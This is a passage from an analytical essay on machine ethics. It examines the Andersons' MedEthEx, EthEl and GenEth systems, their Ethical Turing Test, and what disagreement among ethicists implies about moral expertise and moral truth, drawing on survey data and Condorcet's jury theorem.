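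The rule does capture a distinction that a simple weighing of duties would miss. Let *a*, *n* and *b* be positive weights for autonomy, avoiding harm and benefit. In the case of the deadly infection, accepting is ahead by 3 on autonomy and behind by 4 on each of the other two duties, so a weighted sum gives the right answer only if 3*a* > 4*n* + 4*b*. In the case of the denied cancer, trying again is ahead by 2 on both avoiding harm and benefit and behind by 2 on autonomy, so the weights must satisfy 2*n* + 2*b* > 2*a*, and therefore 4*n* + 4*b* > 4*a*. Together these imply 3*a* > 4*a*, which is impossible. Under the rule, a fully autonomous refusal always prevails, whereas other considerations can outweigh a refusal that is slightly less than fully autonomous. Anderson and colleagues cite this limit of weights as one reason for learning separate clauses.

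The Andersons took their correct answers from *Deciding for Others*, a 1989 book by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from their own project's ethicist, whose views they described as reflecting a general consensus. By "correct", then, they mean that an answer fits the judgements of a very small number of people. They assumed that other bioethicists would agree. That assumption is quite safe for a patient who would rather die than break with a lifelong religious belief, but less so for the patient who has heard a false rumour about a drug, since an ethicist could reasonably think that correcting the rumour shows him more respect than saying nothing.

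### A machine that acts on the rule

Unlike MedEthEx, which is a moral adviser, EthEl (Ethical Eldercare System) is a moral delegate, because it acts on the same rule without asking anyone to approve its choice. Anderson and Anderson explain that it determines when to remind a patient to take medication and when a refusal is serious enough to tell a supervisor. A doctor first enters the time of the dose, the most harm that missing it could do, the most good that taking it could do, and how many hours must pass before that harm occurs or that good is lost. As time passes, the scores for reminding the patient rise. If the patient ignores the reminder, the scores for notifying the supervisor rise too, and EthEl acts once the rule favours it. EthEl might notify the supervisor about a missed heart drug the same afternoon, but never about a missed vitamin.

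The Andersons treat telling the supervisor as equivalent to trying again to persuade the patient, but the analogy is imperfect. A doctor who raises a treatment again is talking to her patient, whereas EthEl reports the patient to somebody else, and none of the three duties in its rule concerns privacy. A rule that ethicists would endorse for one dilemma may therefore omit a duty that matters in another. The Andersons do notice the privacy problem in someone else's machine. In *Machine Ethics*, a book they edited in 2011, they criticise a demonstration of a robot that lectures a woman about her pills while a relative watches over the internet, apparently without her knowledge.

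### GenEth and the car that can take over

MedEthEx started with its duties and scales already defined. Anderson and Anderson (2014) present *GenEth*, a more general program that develops them through dialogue with an ethicist. The ethicist describes a case, lists its morally relevant features, scores them for each action and enters the preferable action. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth flags a contradiction. Assuming both verdicts are right, the ethicist must add a feature that distinguishes the cases or use a finer scale. For example, an ethicist who would challenge one refusal but accept another with the same scores has to work out how they differ. By exposing the inconsistency, GenEth helps the ethicist in the same way a weak moral expert would.

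Anderson and Anderson's main example is a car whose automated controls can take over from the driver. The five relevant features are preventing a collision, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. The table lists the six training cases. Each difference is the preferred action's scores on these features, in the order above, minus the other action's scores.

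| Situation | Preferred action | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave the driver in control | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| The driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | Take over | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |
| The driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital | Leave the driver in control | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) |
| The driver brakes for a bale of hay, with another vehicle close behind and no way to change lanes | Take over | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) |
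| The driver greatly exceeds the speed limit for no apparent reason | Take over | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) |
| The driver is about to hit a person and has not braked | Take over | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) |

The final principle has five clauses. One action is preferable to another if any of them is true:

- It is ahead by at least 1 on staying in lane.
- It is ahead by at least 1 on preventing a collision.
- It is ahead by at least 1 on preventing harm.
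- It is ahead by at least 1 on keeping to the speed limit, and behind by no more than 1 on preventing harm.
- It is behind by no more than 1 on each of staying in lane, autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing harm.

In the drive to hospital, leaving the driver in control is ahead by 2 on preventing harm, so it meets the harm clause. Taking over is ahead by 2 on speed, but it fails the speed clause because it is behind by 2 on harm, and it meets no other clause. The driver should therefore stay in control, as the ethicist thought. When someone is speeding for no apparent reason, the two actions are level on harm and taking over is ahead by 4 on speed, so taking over meets the speed clause.

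Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases cannot cover everything such a car might have to do, and they expect further cases to refine the principle. They also point out that, because the learned clauses are explicit, anyone who objects to a decision can trace it to a clause, and then to the cases behind that clause, to find which of the ethicist's verdicts to dispute.

### When each action beats the other

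The following calculation is our own. Suppose that the car can either keep its lane and hit an object (option A) or leave its lane and avoid the object (option B). Nobody will be hurt either way, and the options are equal on autonomy and speed. If each option scores one point higher on the feature that favours it, A minus B is (−1, 1, 0, 0, 0). This meets the lane clause, so A is preferable to B. But B minus A is (1, −1, 0, 0, 0), which meets the collision clause, so B is also preferable to A. The Andersons often score a violation as −1 and its opposite as 1, which would double these differences, but the same two clauses would still apply.

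A gap in the training is a simpler explanation for this result than a tie between the two actions. None of the six training cases involves a conflict between staying in lane and preventing a collision, so GenEth did not learn which matters more. A tie would also be strange, because if the next lane is clear, most people would much rather the car crossed a line than hit something. A programmer might still read the result as a tie, since Anderson and Anderson allow for equally preferable actions and a real tie would produce the same output. If two actions have identical scores, every difference is zero, and each action meets the last clause.

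Mutual preference cannot mean equality. Suppose three actions differ only in how well they keep the car in its lane, with scores of −1, 0 and 1. The first and second each count as preferable to the other, because the better one meets the lane clause and the worse one, only a point behind, meets the last clause. The same is true of the second and third. But the third is preferable to the first, which is two points behind and meets no clause. If the neighbouring pairs were equal, the first and third would be equal too. Anderson and Anderson say that a principle can define a transitive ranking of actions, but this principle does not.

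Order effects can also return under a fixed rule if it favours each option over the other. Here, a program that checked only whether A is preferable to B would hit the object, while one that checked only the reverse would steer around it.

Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Moral Machines*, discuss the related worry that a machine might go back and forth forever between two opposing duties. Michael Anderson answers that if the duties are so evenly matched, the machine can choose either action when time is up. This may be sensible for a real tie, but it is bad advice in the lane example, because the car may hit an object it could easily have avoided.

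### The Ethical Turing Test

In 1950 Alan Turing suggested testing a machine's intelligence by comparing its answers with a person's. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser later proposed a moral version, in which a judge compares a machine's conduct with a person's. The Andersons thought ordinary human conduct was too low a standard, so they compared their machine with ethicists.

Anderson and Anderson used GenEth to develop principles for medication reminders, treatment refusals, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They then gave five ethicists 28 dilemmas from these domains, and 123 of the 140 answers (88%) matched the system's. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system every time. Among the other four, 95 of 112 answers (85%) matched.

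About 60% of the questions came from the training cases, so they can show whether other ethicists share the project's verdicts but not whether the principles extend to new situations. The remaining 40% would be a better test of that, but Anderson and Anderson do not calculate a separate score for them. They expect to improve the overall result by rewording the questions to make the relevant features clearer. That might remove misunderstandings, but it might also steer the ethicists towards the features the system already uses.

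Anderson and Anderson believe that the ethicists reached a consensus on all 28 dilemmas, because a majority agreed with the system each time. All five agreed with it on 17 dilemmas. The other 11 drew 17 dissenting answers. None drew more than two, so two ethicists must have dissented on six dilemmas and one on the other five. The project's ethicist, who helped to train the system, never dissented, so the other four split evenly on those six. A three-to-two majority that depends on that ethicist's answer is not much of a consensus. The next section considers whether even unanimous ethicists are likely to be right.

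Treatment refusal was the most contested domain. Anderson and Anderson reply that agreement was clearer in the other three domains, and that people are less likely to want an autonomous system for treatment refusal because the decisions are so sensitive. This is a reasonable defence of GenEth. But the Andersons had begun with medical dilemmas partly because they thought bioethicists agreed more than ethicists in other fields, and MedEthEx's rule depends on an assumed consensus about treatment refusal.

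### Disagreement and the single correct position

Anderson and Anderson reject ethical relativism, the view that what is right depends on what a person or society believes. They argue that a relativist cannot criticise a society's practices, however terrible, if most of its members approve of them, and cannot even say that tolerance is absolutely good. They think relativists dwell on unresolved issues such as abortion and overlook how much people have come to agree on, including that slavery is wrong.

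In 2007 the Andersons added that disagreement among experts does not make all their views equally correct, and that most ethicists believe in striving for a single correct position. To find it, ethicists would need to show that one position follows from principles they all accept, or that it fits better with their other shared beliefs. The Andersons would therefore likely reject premise (3).

Their case against relativism does not go that far, because even a moral realist can accept premise (3). Seeking a single correct position makes sense for abortion, where each side thinks the other is mistaken. For the ventilator, the correct position may be that neither patient has the better claim.

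The Andersons are more cautious about what machines should do in the meantime. In 2014 they wrote that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree about what is correct. They had said much the same in 2009, and accepted that this would prevent people from using machines in some of the ways they would like. They tell AI researchers to defer to ethicists about acceptable behaviour, and call it unwise to develop autonomous machines for areas where ethicists disagree. This is consistent with their hope for a single correct position. A disputed question may have an answer, but machines have no one to learn it from until ethicists agree on it.

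This policy would keep machines away from many questions without a right answer, but not all of them, because ethicists can agree that two options are equally good. Five ethicists might all agree, for example, that neither ventilator patient has the stronger claim. They could not enter that verdict in GenEth, because every training case must include a preferable action. They could instead enter a different comparison, with fairness among its features, in which drawing lots is preferable to serving whoever arrived first.

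### Who notices a hard case?

Anderson and Anderson write that people can find the boundary between agreed and disputed questions simply by looking at where there is consensus. A designer might manage this for a whole area of work, and decide to build machines for medication reminders but not for abortion counselling. Individual cases are harder, because ethicists can agree about most refusals of treatment and still disagree about the one a doctor is facing. A person or a machine then has to recognise that this case is disputed.

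The Andersons wanted an adviser that could leave hard decisions to its user, but MedEthEx is poorly suited to identifying those decisions. It receives three scores for each action, and these scores don't indicate whether ethicists would disagree about the case. Its rule also favours exactly one action in each of the 18 possible cases, so it never marks a case as hard.

A doctor may be able to tell whether a patient's refusal of treatment is fully autonomous, but the program cannot. This is often the hardest question about a refusal, and she has to answer it before the program can give a verdict. If the patient is likely to die, changing the autonomy score for accepting his refusal from 2 to 1 reverses the program's advice. Two ethicists could accept the same rule and still disagree about the patient, because one thinks his refusal reflects a settled conviction and the other thinks it reflects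 despair. Anderson and Anderson say GenEth helps here because it can show whether people disagree about which features are present, to what degree, or how much they matter. That would help a committee more than a doctor who has to decide alone that afternoon.

In a moving car, there may be nobody to pass the decision to. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), Ben Byford cites research suggesting that it is too optimistic to expect passengers in self-driving cars to stay alert. He thinks it may be safer never to give them back control, or at least never at short notice. If he is right, a car that detected a disputed case would still have to decide what to do itself.

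Anderson and Anderson raise the possibility of attaching a degree of certainty to each clause, perhaps based on how large a majority of ethicists supported the training cases behind it. This might help because a machine could then ask for guidance, when there is time, if its verdict rested on a narrow majority. It would catch disputes the ethicists have already had, but not the lane problem, because ethicists could agree unanimously on every training case behind the lane and collision clauses without ever having considered what to do when the two clauses conflict.

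### Critics, replies and later work

Some critics, including van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2019), doubt that anyone should build such machines. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, they examine six reasons people give for building them, including that such machines are inevitable, that they will prevent harm and that they will reason better than people do. They also distinguish between working in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. Their example is Corti, a system that warns a human call handler that a caller may be having a heart attack. Lives depend on the system, but the call handler makes the final decision.

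The Andersons reply in Poulsen and colleagues that they accept the distinction and have never wanted to hand every moral role to a machine. Where the ethics is not agreed, they recommend keeping humans in the loop. But they consider it inevitable that autonomous machines will do things of ethical significance, and they argue that such machines need ethical principles. They add that a machine is not responsible for what it does, so its designers and builders should be blamed for its unethical behaviour. The reply is fair, but it makes designers responsible for knowing where the agreement ends, and the Andersons have said little about how designers could know this in each case.

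Adam Poulsen, another contributor, argues for a similar restriction for a different reason. He thinks that without absolute moral truths, machines should have only limited moral freedom and make ethical decisions only in situations that people have specified in advance. A care robot might adapt its behaviour to what a particular patient values, whereas a surgical robot should simply be safe. The care robot needs to know what the patient cares about, which is a question with an answer, but it doesn't have to know better than the patient what is right.

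Anderson and Anderson name Bruce McLaren among the colleagues who are uncomfortable with letting machines make ethical decisions. McLaren's program for engineers finds past cases and principles relevant to a new dilemma, and leaves the judgement to the engineer. This is the kind of help a weak moral expert offers, and it does not depend on the dilemma having a right answer.

*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) is mainly about systems that combine many people's preferences. Baum and Slavkovik say that no moral theory has enough support to serve as a common standard, so designers are tempted to let machines reflect what people collectively want. They argue that this only shifts the moral choices, because someone still has to decide whose judgements count, how to collect them and how to combine them. They do not discuss GenEth, but the same questions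 apply to a panel of ethicists. In the Ethical Turing Test, five different ethicists could have reversed some of the narrow majorities.

Their main example shows how much can depend on the way a program combines moral considerations. The program has to decide whether to remove a post containing "Napalm Girl", a famous war photograph that shows a naked child. Removing it protects children's dignity but suppresses a historical document. Keeping the post wins by two to one if the program counts the considerations in favour of each option, but the options tie if it looks only at the most important consideration for each. A tie in a program's output may therefore come from the designer's choice of method, just as GenEth's came from a gap in its training.

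Baum and Slavkovik also say that a moral machine needs a way to handle cases in which no option is permissible. It might pick the least objectionable option, ask a person or put off acting. MedEthEx has no such procedure, because it always recommends either accepting the refusal or trying again.

The Andersons have not changed their basic approach. The journal version, *GenEth* (2018), still proposes that the principles guiding machines come from a consensus of ethicists, and the project's website, Machine Ethics, lists finding such a consensus as the first of four steps. It also lists later projects on explanation in a "value-driven agent" and on incorporating public opinion in policy decisions. The public opinion project is slightly surprising. In 2007, the Andersons responded to other researchers' plan to have machines learn ethics from majority opinion on the web by suggesting that people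 would expect better than average conduct from a machine.

In the 2021 interview, Michael Anderson does not see how anyone could guarantee that systems based on deep learning will behave ethically, since they learn from data that nobody has vetted and their workings are hard to inspect. GenEth's principles come with no guarantee either, but they are short enough to check by hand, and a reader can find the problem with the lane by working through the five clauses.

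## What disagreement among ethicists shows about expertise

The Andersons treat agreement among ethicists as a guide to the right answer. How reliable that guide is depends on how often each ethicist is right and whether they formed their views independently.

Critics of moral expertise usually point to disagreement among ethicists. Some conclude that nobody is a moral expert, or at least nobody an outsider has reason to follow. Others conclude that there are no moral truths for an expert to know. Neither conclusion implies the other. There is a truth about how many hairs Caesar had when he died, but nobody is an expert on it. And someone who doubts there are moral truths can still think an ethicist is good at working out what a principle implies.

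If there are no moral experts, premise (1) of the expertise argument gives nobody a reason to rely on a delegate, even when a question has a right answer. If there are no moral truths, premise (3) holds for every dilemma, not just some, at least if a right answer must be right regardless of what people think.

Singh (2020), in *Moral Realism and Expert Disagreement*, points out a tension between two conclusions that people draw from disagreement among ethicists, that there are no moral experts and that there are no moral truths. If moral philosophers are no better than other people at moral questions, then ignorance and bias can explain their disputes, as they explain disputes among laypeople. The first conclusion therefore weakens the case for the second.

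### The most a divided panel can get right

Suppose 100 ethicists answer a yes-or-no question that has one right answer, and 62 of them say yes. If the right answer is yes, 62% of the panel is right, and if it is no, 38% is right. The panel's average accuracy therefore cannot exceed 62%, however well trained its members are. When a question has more than two possible answers, average accuracy still cannot exceed the share of the panel that chose the most popular one.

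This cap applies to the ethicists' average accuracy, not to each ethicist. The 62 might all be excellent judges, but a doctor who can't tell good judges from bad and asks one of the 100 at random has at most a 62% chance of hearing the right answer. That could still help her, because premise (1) compares the ethicist with the doctor. If she would be right only 55% of the time on her own, a 62% chance is an improvement. But she can't tell from the split alone whether the chance is 62% or 38%.

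Experts sometimes show no visible advantage over the public. Gregg (2024), in *Bioethics Should Not Seek to Reflect Public Opinion*, discusses a survey in which half of American bioethicists and half of the American public thought clinicians could ethically assist in a death that the patient had initiated. If that view is correct, the bioethicists did no better than the public on this question, and if it is wrong, at most half of either group was right.

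Bioethicists generally favoured allocating ventilators to prevent death regardless of age, whereas the public favoured giving them to younger patients first. If exactly one of these views is correct, one group was more accurate, but counting opinions can't show which. A doctor who assumes it was the bioethicists is relying on some other reason to trust them, such as their training.

### How philosophers divide

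In October and November 2020, the PhilPapers Survey asked philosophers up to 100 questions about their views. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports that 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers invited, or 23%, completed it. The respondents may therefore be unrepresentative, and most were not specialists in ethics.

Two of the questions were about a runaway trolley heading for five people. In the first version, someone can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge. The survey also asked which general theory of ethics is correct. Consequentialists judge actions by their outcomes, deontologists hold that duties can forbid an action even when it has the best outcome, and virtue ethicists start from what makes someone a good person. The table gives the percentage of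 respondents who accepted or leaned towards each answer.

| Question | Most popular answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of ethics | Virtue ethics, 37.0% | Deontology, 32.1%; consequentialism, 30.6%; other, 18.2% |
| Trolley with a switch | Switch, 63.4% | Don't switch, 13.3%; other, 23.4% |
| Footbridge | Don't push, 56.0% | Push, 22.0%; other, 22.0% |
| Abortion in the first trimester | Permissible, 81.7% | Impermissible, 13.1%; other, 5.4% |
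| Capital punishment | Impermissible, 75.1% | Permissible, 17.7%; other, 7.1% |

Respondents could endorse more than one theory. Only 25.0% endorsed virtue ethics alone, though this was still more than endorsed either of the other two alone. If only one of the three theories is correct, at least three in five of the philosophers surveyed did not endorse it.

At most about 63% of respondents answered the trolley question correctly, and at most 56% answered the footbridge question correctly. Both shares could be much lower. The survey asked what one ought to do, so a philosopher who thinks that switching and not switching are both permissible would probably choose "other". If that view is correct, no more than 23% of respondents got the trolley question right.

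Bourget and Chalmers also report views on the ethics of eating meat. Of all respondents, 44.9% accepted or leaned towards vegetarianism or veganism, compared with 48.7% of specialists in normative ethics, who study what people ought to do. The specialists were closer to an even split, so their average accuracy on this question can't be much above half.

Philosophers agree much more about capital punishment and early abortion than about ethical theory. People with different theories can reach the same verdict for different reasons. A consequentialist may oppose capital punishment because she thinks executions do no good, and a deontologist may oppose it because he thinks the state has no right to kill. So a hospital should not assume that its ethicists will disagree about a patient just because they follow different theories.

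### When a majority is better than its members

A majority can be right more often than the people in it. The French mathematician Condorcet proved this in 1785 for judges who answer a yes-or-no question independently and are each more likely than not to be right. Independence means that, whatever the right answer is, one judge's mistake does not make another's more likely.

Suppose that each of five judges is right with probability *p*. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are, which has the probability

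10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

When *p* is 0.6, the three terms are about 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the majority is right 68% of the time. The table shows how this result changes with the judges' accuracy and the size of the panel.

| Accuracy of each judge | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 98% |
| 75% | 90% | Over 99.9% |

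A larger panel helps only if its members are right more often than chance. If each is right half the time, adding members does not make the panel more accurate, and if they are worse than chance, a large panel is almost certain to choose the wrong answer.

Under the same assumptions, five judges who are each right 60% of the time will all be right in 7.8% of cases and all be wrong in 1.0%. When they are unanimous, they are therefore right about 88% of the time. That would be good support for the Andersons' method if the ethicists were independent.

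Suppose instead that all five judges learned their answers from one teacher, who is right 60% of the time. They will always agree, but will be right only 60% of the time. If they repeat the teacher's answer in half the cases and judge independently in the other half, their majority is right about 64% of the time.

Ethicists learn from different teachers, but they read many of the same books and learn to argue from the same examples. Of the 1,785 philosophers in the PhilPapers Survey, 1,430 identified with the analytic tradition, the style of philosophy that dominates English-speaking universities. If that training contains a mistake, many of them are likely to share it. Bioethicists may also share political views or experience of the same hospitals.

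How strongly the panel's 62-to-38 split supports the majority view depends on whether its 100 ethicists reached their views independently. If they did, and each was right 60% of the time, that split would be (0.6/0.4)²⁴, or about 17,000, times more likely if the majority was right than if it was wrong. A 62-to-38 vote doesn't justify that much confidence. It is more likely that many of the ethicists share their reasons, and so count for far fewer than 100 separate opinions.

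The theorem also doesn't show that ethicists are better than chance, because it has to assume that they are. Bourget and Chalmers say it isn't clear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth, so they don't present their figures as a guide to what is true.

When a question has no right answer, the formula does not apply, because *p*, the probability that a judge answers correctly, is undefined. If four of five ethicists would give the ventilator to the first of two patients with equal claims, the hospital has learned only how those ethicists would choose. Asking another hundred would not show who ought to get it. But there is a right answer to whether either patient has a better claim. The answer is no, and a majority of good, independent judges would probably reach it.

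### Cross and the problem of equal credentials

Cross (2015), in *Moral Philosophy, Moral Expertise, and the Argument from Disagreement*, defends an argument that, as he notes, both sides in the debate about moral expertise had rejected. He applies it to one practical issue at a time. Step by step, it goes like this:

(a) Moral philosophers disagree about the issue.

(b) The philosophers who disagree have more or less equal credentials on it.

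(c) When both of these are true, people who are not philosophers have no good reason to defer to the philosophers' views.

(d) So they have no good reason to defer to philosophers about that issue.

Cross's point concerns a doctor advised by two equally qualified ethicists, one in favour of assisting a patient's death and one against. The doctor can't defer to both, and their credentials give her no reason to prefer either. Moral experts could still exist, since one of the ethicists might be right, and even reliably so.

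Disagreement among doctors raises a similar problem, but it need not discredit medicine, because patients can sometimes compare results. When two equally qualified surgeons disagree about an operation, a patient can't tell which to trust until he finds out whose patients do better. Outsiders have no comparable record for ethicists, because of the credentials problem, so in ethics they will more often be unable to decide whom to trust.

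Step (c) is too strong if it ignores how many experts take each side. Suppose ninety ethicists would accept a patient's refusal and ten with equal credentials would challenge it. Unless the ninety merely repeat one another, the doctor has some reason to think they are more likely to be right. Cross's argument works best for questions like assisted death, on which American bioethicists are evenly split, and less well for questions like capital punishment, which philosophers oppose by about four to one.

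Step (a) is false of some issues. *Bioethicists' Perspectives on Ethical Research*, which reports on the survey Gregg discusses, found areas of consensus among the 824 bioethicists who responded. *Affirming the Existence and Legitimacy of Secular Bioethical Consensus* (2023) argues that secular clinical ethicists have a consensus on which to base recommendations about patients. People who write about clinical ethics dispute whether such a consensus exists, and consensus can also come from shared training. Still, Cross's argument gives no reason to ignore ethicists where they agree.

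Finally, ethicists who disagree about verdicts can still have other kinds of expertise. Almassi (2019), in *Skepticism and Pluralism on Ethics Expertise*, argues that scepticism about ethics expertise often rests on the contestable assumption that such expertise is a single thing. Two ethicists can reach opposite conclusions about assisted death and still both be good at spotting fallacies and relevant facts. A doctor could hear the case for each side from them and then decide for herself. Matheson, McElreath and Nobis (2018), in *Moral Experts, Deference & Disagreement*, ask what people should think and do when moral experts disagree, a question that makes sense only if experts can disagree and still be experts.

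### McGrath on controversial moral beliefs

Sarah McGrath argued in 2008 that people lack knowledge of the answers to hotly contested moral questions. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, explains and criticises her argument. She gives "controversial" a technical sense, which she marks with capital letters. A belief is CONTROVERSIAL if someone else denies it and the believer has no more reason to suspect that person of error than to suspect herself. Her argument has two premises:

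- Our beliefs about hotly contested moral questions are CONTROVERSIAL.
- CONTROVERSIAL beliefs do not amount to knowledge.

It follows that our beliefs about these questions do not amount to knowledge.

A belief can be controversial in the ordinary sense without being CONTROVERSIAL. Many people reject evolution, but those who accept it can point to near-agreement among biologists. McGrath thinks that no one can point to similar agreement among experts on contested moral questions, because of the credentials problem and because moral philosophers have examined these questions thoroughly without converging on answers. She also doubts that studying arguments is the best moral training, and suggests that it might be better to grow up among virtuous people who spend little time scrutinising their views.

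Even if true, her conclusion would not rule out relying on an expert. Premise (1) is about whether the delegate is more likely to be right, not whether the delegate knows the answer. A doctor with a 60% chance of being right would have reason to rely on a committee with a 70% chance, though neither figure is high enough for knowledge. Her first premise is a stronger objection, because if the doctor has no more reason to suspect error in herself than in the committee, she has no reason to think the committee is more likely to be right.

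Sherman also finds the first premise more troubling than the conclusion. He accepts that people should give about equal weight to the opinions of those who are equally well placed to judge. But he rejects what he calls the Moral Peer View, that people should regard everyone else as equally well placed to judge moral questions.

Together these two principles would let opinion polls settle moral questions. Sherman sees nothing inherently wrong with human cloning, though he has doubts. A 2014 Gallup poll found that a large majority of Americans thought cloning wrong. If each of them is as likely to be right as he is, he should become confident of their view, not just less sure of his own. He adds that if propaganda could make an opinion popular faster than argument could, the Moral Peer View would imply that propaganda is the better guide to moral truth.

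McGrath has conceded that people are not always peers. In reply to the philosopher Nathan King, she agreed that abolitionists had good reason to distrust some defenders of slavery, whose financial interests skewed their judgement. She doubted that anyone could identify such a clear advantage for either side of a current controversy.

Sherman suggests that someone may claim an advantage over her opponents if most people with a view on the matter agree that it is an advantage, if her opponents would probably have to admit this on reflection, and if she can explain why they haven't noticed that they lack it. He thinks he passes this test on same-sex marriage and equality between men and women, both of which he supports. Many opponents, he says, refuse to consider that they might be wrong, which prevents them from correcting any mistakes. Many prefer familiar arrangements, although almost everyone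 believes that this preference led people in the past to resist moral progress. And many, he adds, have never learned about common errors such as confirmation bias, the tendency to notice only evidence that supports what one already believes.

It is enough that most people without these faults agree with him, even if most people on his side have them.

Sherman admits that he has no hard evidence for these claims, and that his main reason for thinking he lacks comparable faults is that he has looked and not found any. That is weak evidence, since his opponents could say the same. The order effects described earlier weaken it further, because they suggest that philosophical training does not protect people from bias. But he treats each explanation as a hypothesis that people should test. For example, he wonders whether some people oppose assisted suicide because they are uncomfortable thinking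 about their own deaths. If so, people who have had to face death should be more likely to approve of assisted suicide, other things being equal.

This reply succeeds against the Moral Peer View. An ethicist who has read both sides of a debate may well have an advantage over someone who has never considered it. The reply is much less helpful to the doctor with two ethicists who disagree, because both have read the arguments and probably know about confirmation bias. Sherman acknowledges a similar limit when he discusses John Finnis, a philosopher who opposes same-sex marriage. He does not accuse Finnis of any of these faults, and can say only that people like Finnis are a small minority among those well placed to judge.

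The number of people on each side therefore matters here too. In 2011 McGrath wrote that a single equally credible opponent is enough to make a belief CONTROVERSIAL. Sherman replies that he prefers her 2008 position, which treated a lopsided split of opinion as a reason to suspect that the few dissenters were wrong. On that position, her argument applies only to questions on which well-placed people are fairly evenly divided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes research indicating clear majorities in several debates in applied ethics, so her argument would apply to fewer questions than she supposed.

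### From disagreement to no moral truths

The argument against moral truth begins with the same disputes. Singh attributes a version to Brian Leiter, who finds it in Nietzsche. Moral philosophers have argued carefully for centuries and still disagree about the foundations of their subject, whereas long inquiry in the natural sciences tends to produce agreement. According to Leiter, the best explanation is that there are no objective moral facts to discover, which is a form of moral anti-realism.

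Singh replies that the argument undermines itself. Philosophers have also long disagreed about whether objective moral facts exist. If lasting disagreement among experts is a sign that there is no fact of the matter, then there is no fact about that question either, and so anti-realism is not objectively true.

Thomas Pölzler, whom Singh discusses, tries to avoid this result by explaining each dispute differently. Historians may disagree because documents are missing, and physicists because nobody has yet built the equipment to test a theory. Disagreement about anti-realism might result from philosophers' own biases. Singh answers that anti-realists' biases may equally well be keeping them from seeing the truth. He also thinks that moral disputes, like those in history and physics, can have causes compatible with there being a right answer. Unless anti-realists can find a relevant difference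 between moral disputes and the others, they have no reason to treat them differently. If they do find one, their argument will depend on that difference rather than on the disagreement.

Singh also argues that anyone who calls anti-realism the "best" explanation has already accepted an objective standard for judging explanations, which he thinks makes it easier to accept objective moral standards. This argument is less persuasive, because someone can think some ways of explaining a dispute are better than others without thinking the same about ways of treating a patient. Singh acknowledges that philosophers disagree about how similar the two kinds of standard are.

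Singh's last argument draws on Hanno Sauer, who holds that objective truths usually take painstaking work to discover, so widespread moral agreement would be a sign that morality is not objective. By the same reasoning, disagreement would favour realism. Singh concludes that since people can use disagreement to support either realism or anti-realism, it is evidence for neither.

Evidence favours whichever view makes it more likely, even if both sides claim it. Suppose lasting disagreement among ethicists has a 90% chance of arising if there are no moral facts, and a 60% chance if there are facts but they are hard to discover. Someone who began by thinking these two views equally likely should then put the chance that there are no moral facts at 60%. Disagreement would be evidence against moral facts, but not very strong evidence, and it would be weaker the harder one expects moral questions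 to be.

### Explaining disagreement without giving up on truth

Realists have several explanations of why people disagree about questions that have right answers. People may disagree about ordinary facts, as when supporters and opponents of the death penalty differ over whether it deters murder. They may resist a moral view because it would condemn something they want to do. They may also be prejudiced, lack imagination or not have thought enough about how their beliefs fit together.

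These explanations are least convincing for philosophers, who have had more time than most people to correct such mistakes. Derek Parfit replied that secular moral reasoning has a fairly short history, because religion constrained it for so long, and that it is too early to give up hope of agreement. Singh adds that moral questions are difficult, even for experts, and often emotionally charged. He thinks this difficulty is some reason to be a realist. But a question can also be hard to settle when it has no answer, so the difficulty seems only to make disagreement less of a problem for realists.

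Philosophers call a disagreement *radical* if it would persist even in the best conditions for inquiry that people could hope for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a possible example from the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, who studied why white Southerners in the United States were more accepting of violence in response to insults than white Northerners. They traced the difference to settlers from herding communities, where a reputation for retaliating helped a man protect his cattle from theft. John Doris and others argue that the two groups might still disagree if they knew all the same facts. But Cohen and Nisbett did not show that the disagreement would survive careful reflection by both sides, and it is hard to see how anyone could show this by observing people who have not reflected in that way.

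### Which disagreements suggest a missing answer?

Two doctors may disagree about whether to challenge a patient's refusal of treatment because only one of them thinks the patient is depressed. A good psychiatric assessment could end their dispute, so their disagreement isn't evidence that the moral question has no answer. The same is true if one doctor has a financial interest in the treatment or hasn't heard the other's reasons. Even a dispute that nobody can settle may rest on a missing fact, because the patient may die before anyone finds out what he wanted.

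The even split among bioethicists over assisted death is slightly better evidence that the question has no right answer, since they presumably know the main facts and arguments. But we would also expect a split over a difficult question that has a right answer, and Sherman's suggestion about discomfort with death is another possible explanation. If bioethicists on both sides are confident that the others are mistaken, that also counts against there being no right answer, because, as the first section explained, people who understand a question well would be likely to notice if it had none.

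Disagreement suggests more strongly that a dilemma has no single right answer if the people involved are informed and disinterested, understand one another's reasons, and remain divided as they learn more, but don't think those who choose differently are making a mistake. Their willingness to compromise is a further clue. Singh describes David Enoch's argument contrasting disputes about preferences with disputes about facts. Two friends who want to see different films should compromise. But if one thinks they must help a dying animal by the road and the other doesn't care, the first is justified in refusing to compromise. Similarly, most doctors would be appalled at a proposal to toss a coin over whether to treat a competent patient by force, though they might accept a lottery to choose between two patients with equal claims to treatment.

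A willingness to draw lots is not decisive evidence that a dilemma has no right answer, because people also accept lotteries when they lack information. A doctor might toss a coin between two drugs if she had no idea which would work, even though one of them would save her patient. She has to be fairly sure that no further fact would favor one option before she takes that willingness as a sign that no answer exists.

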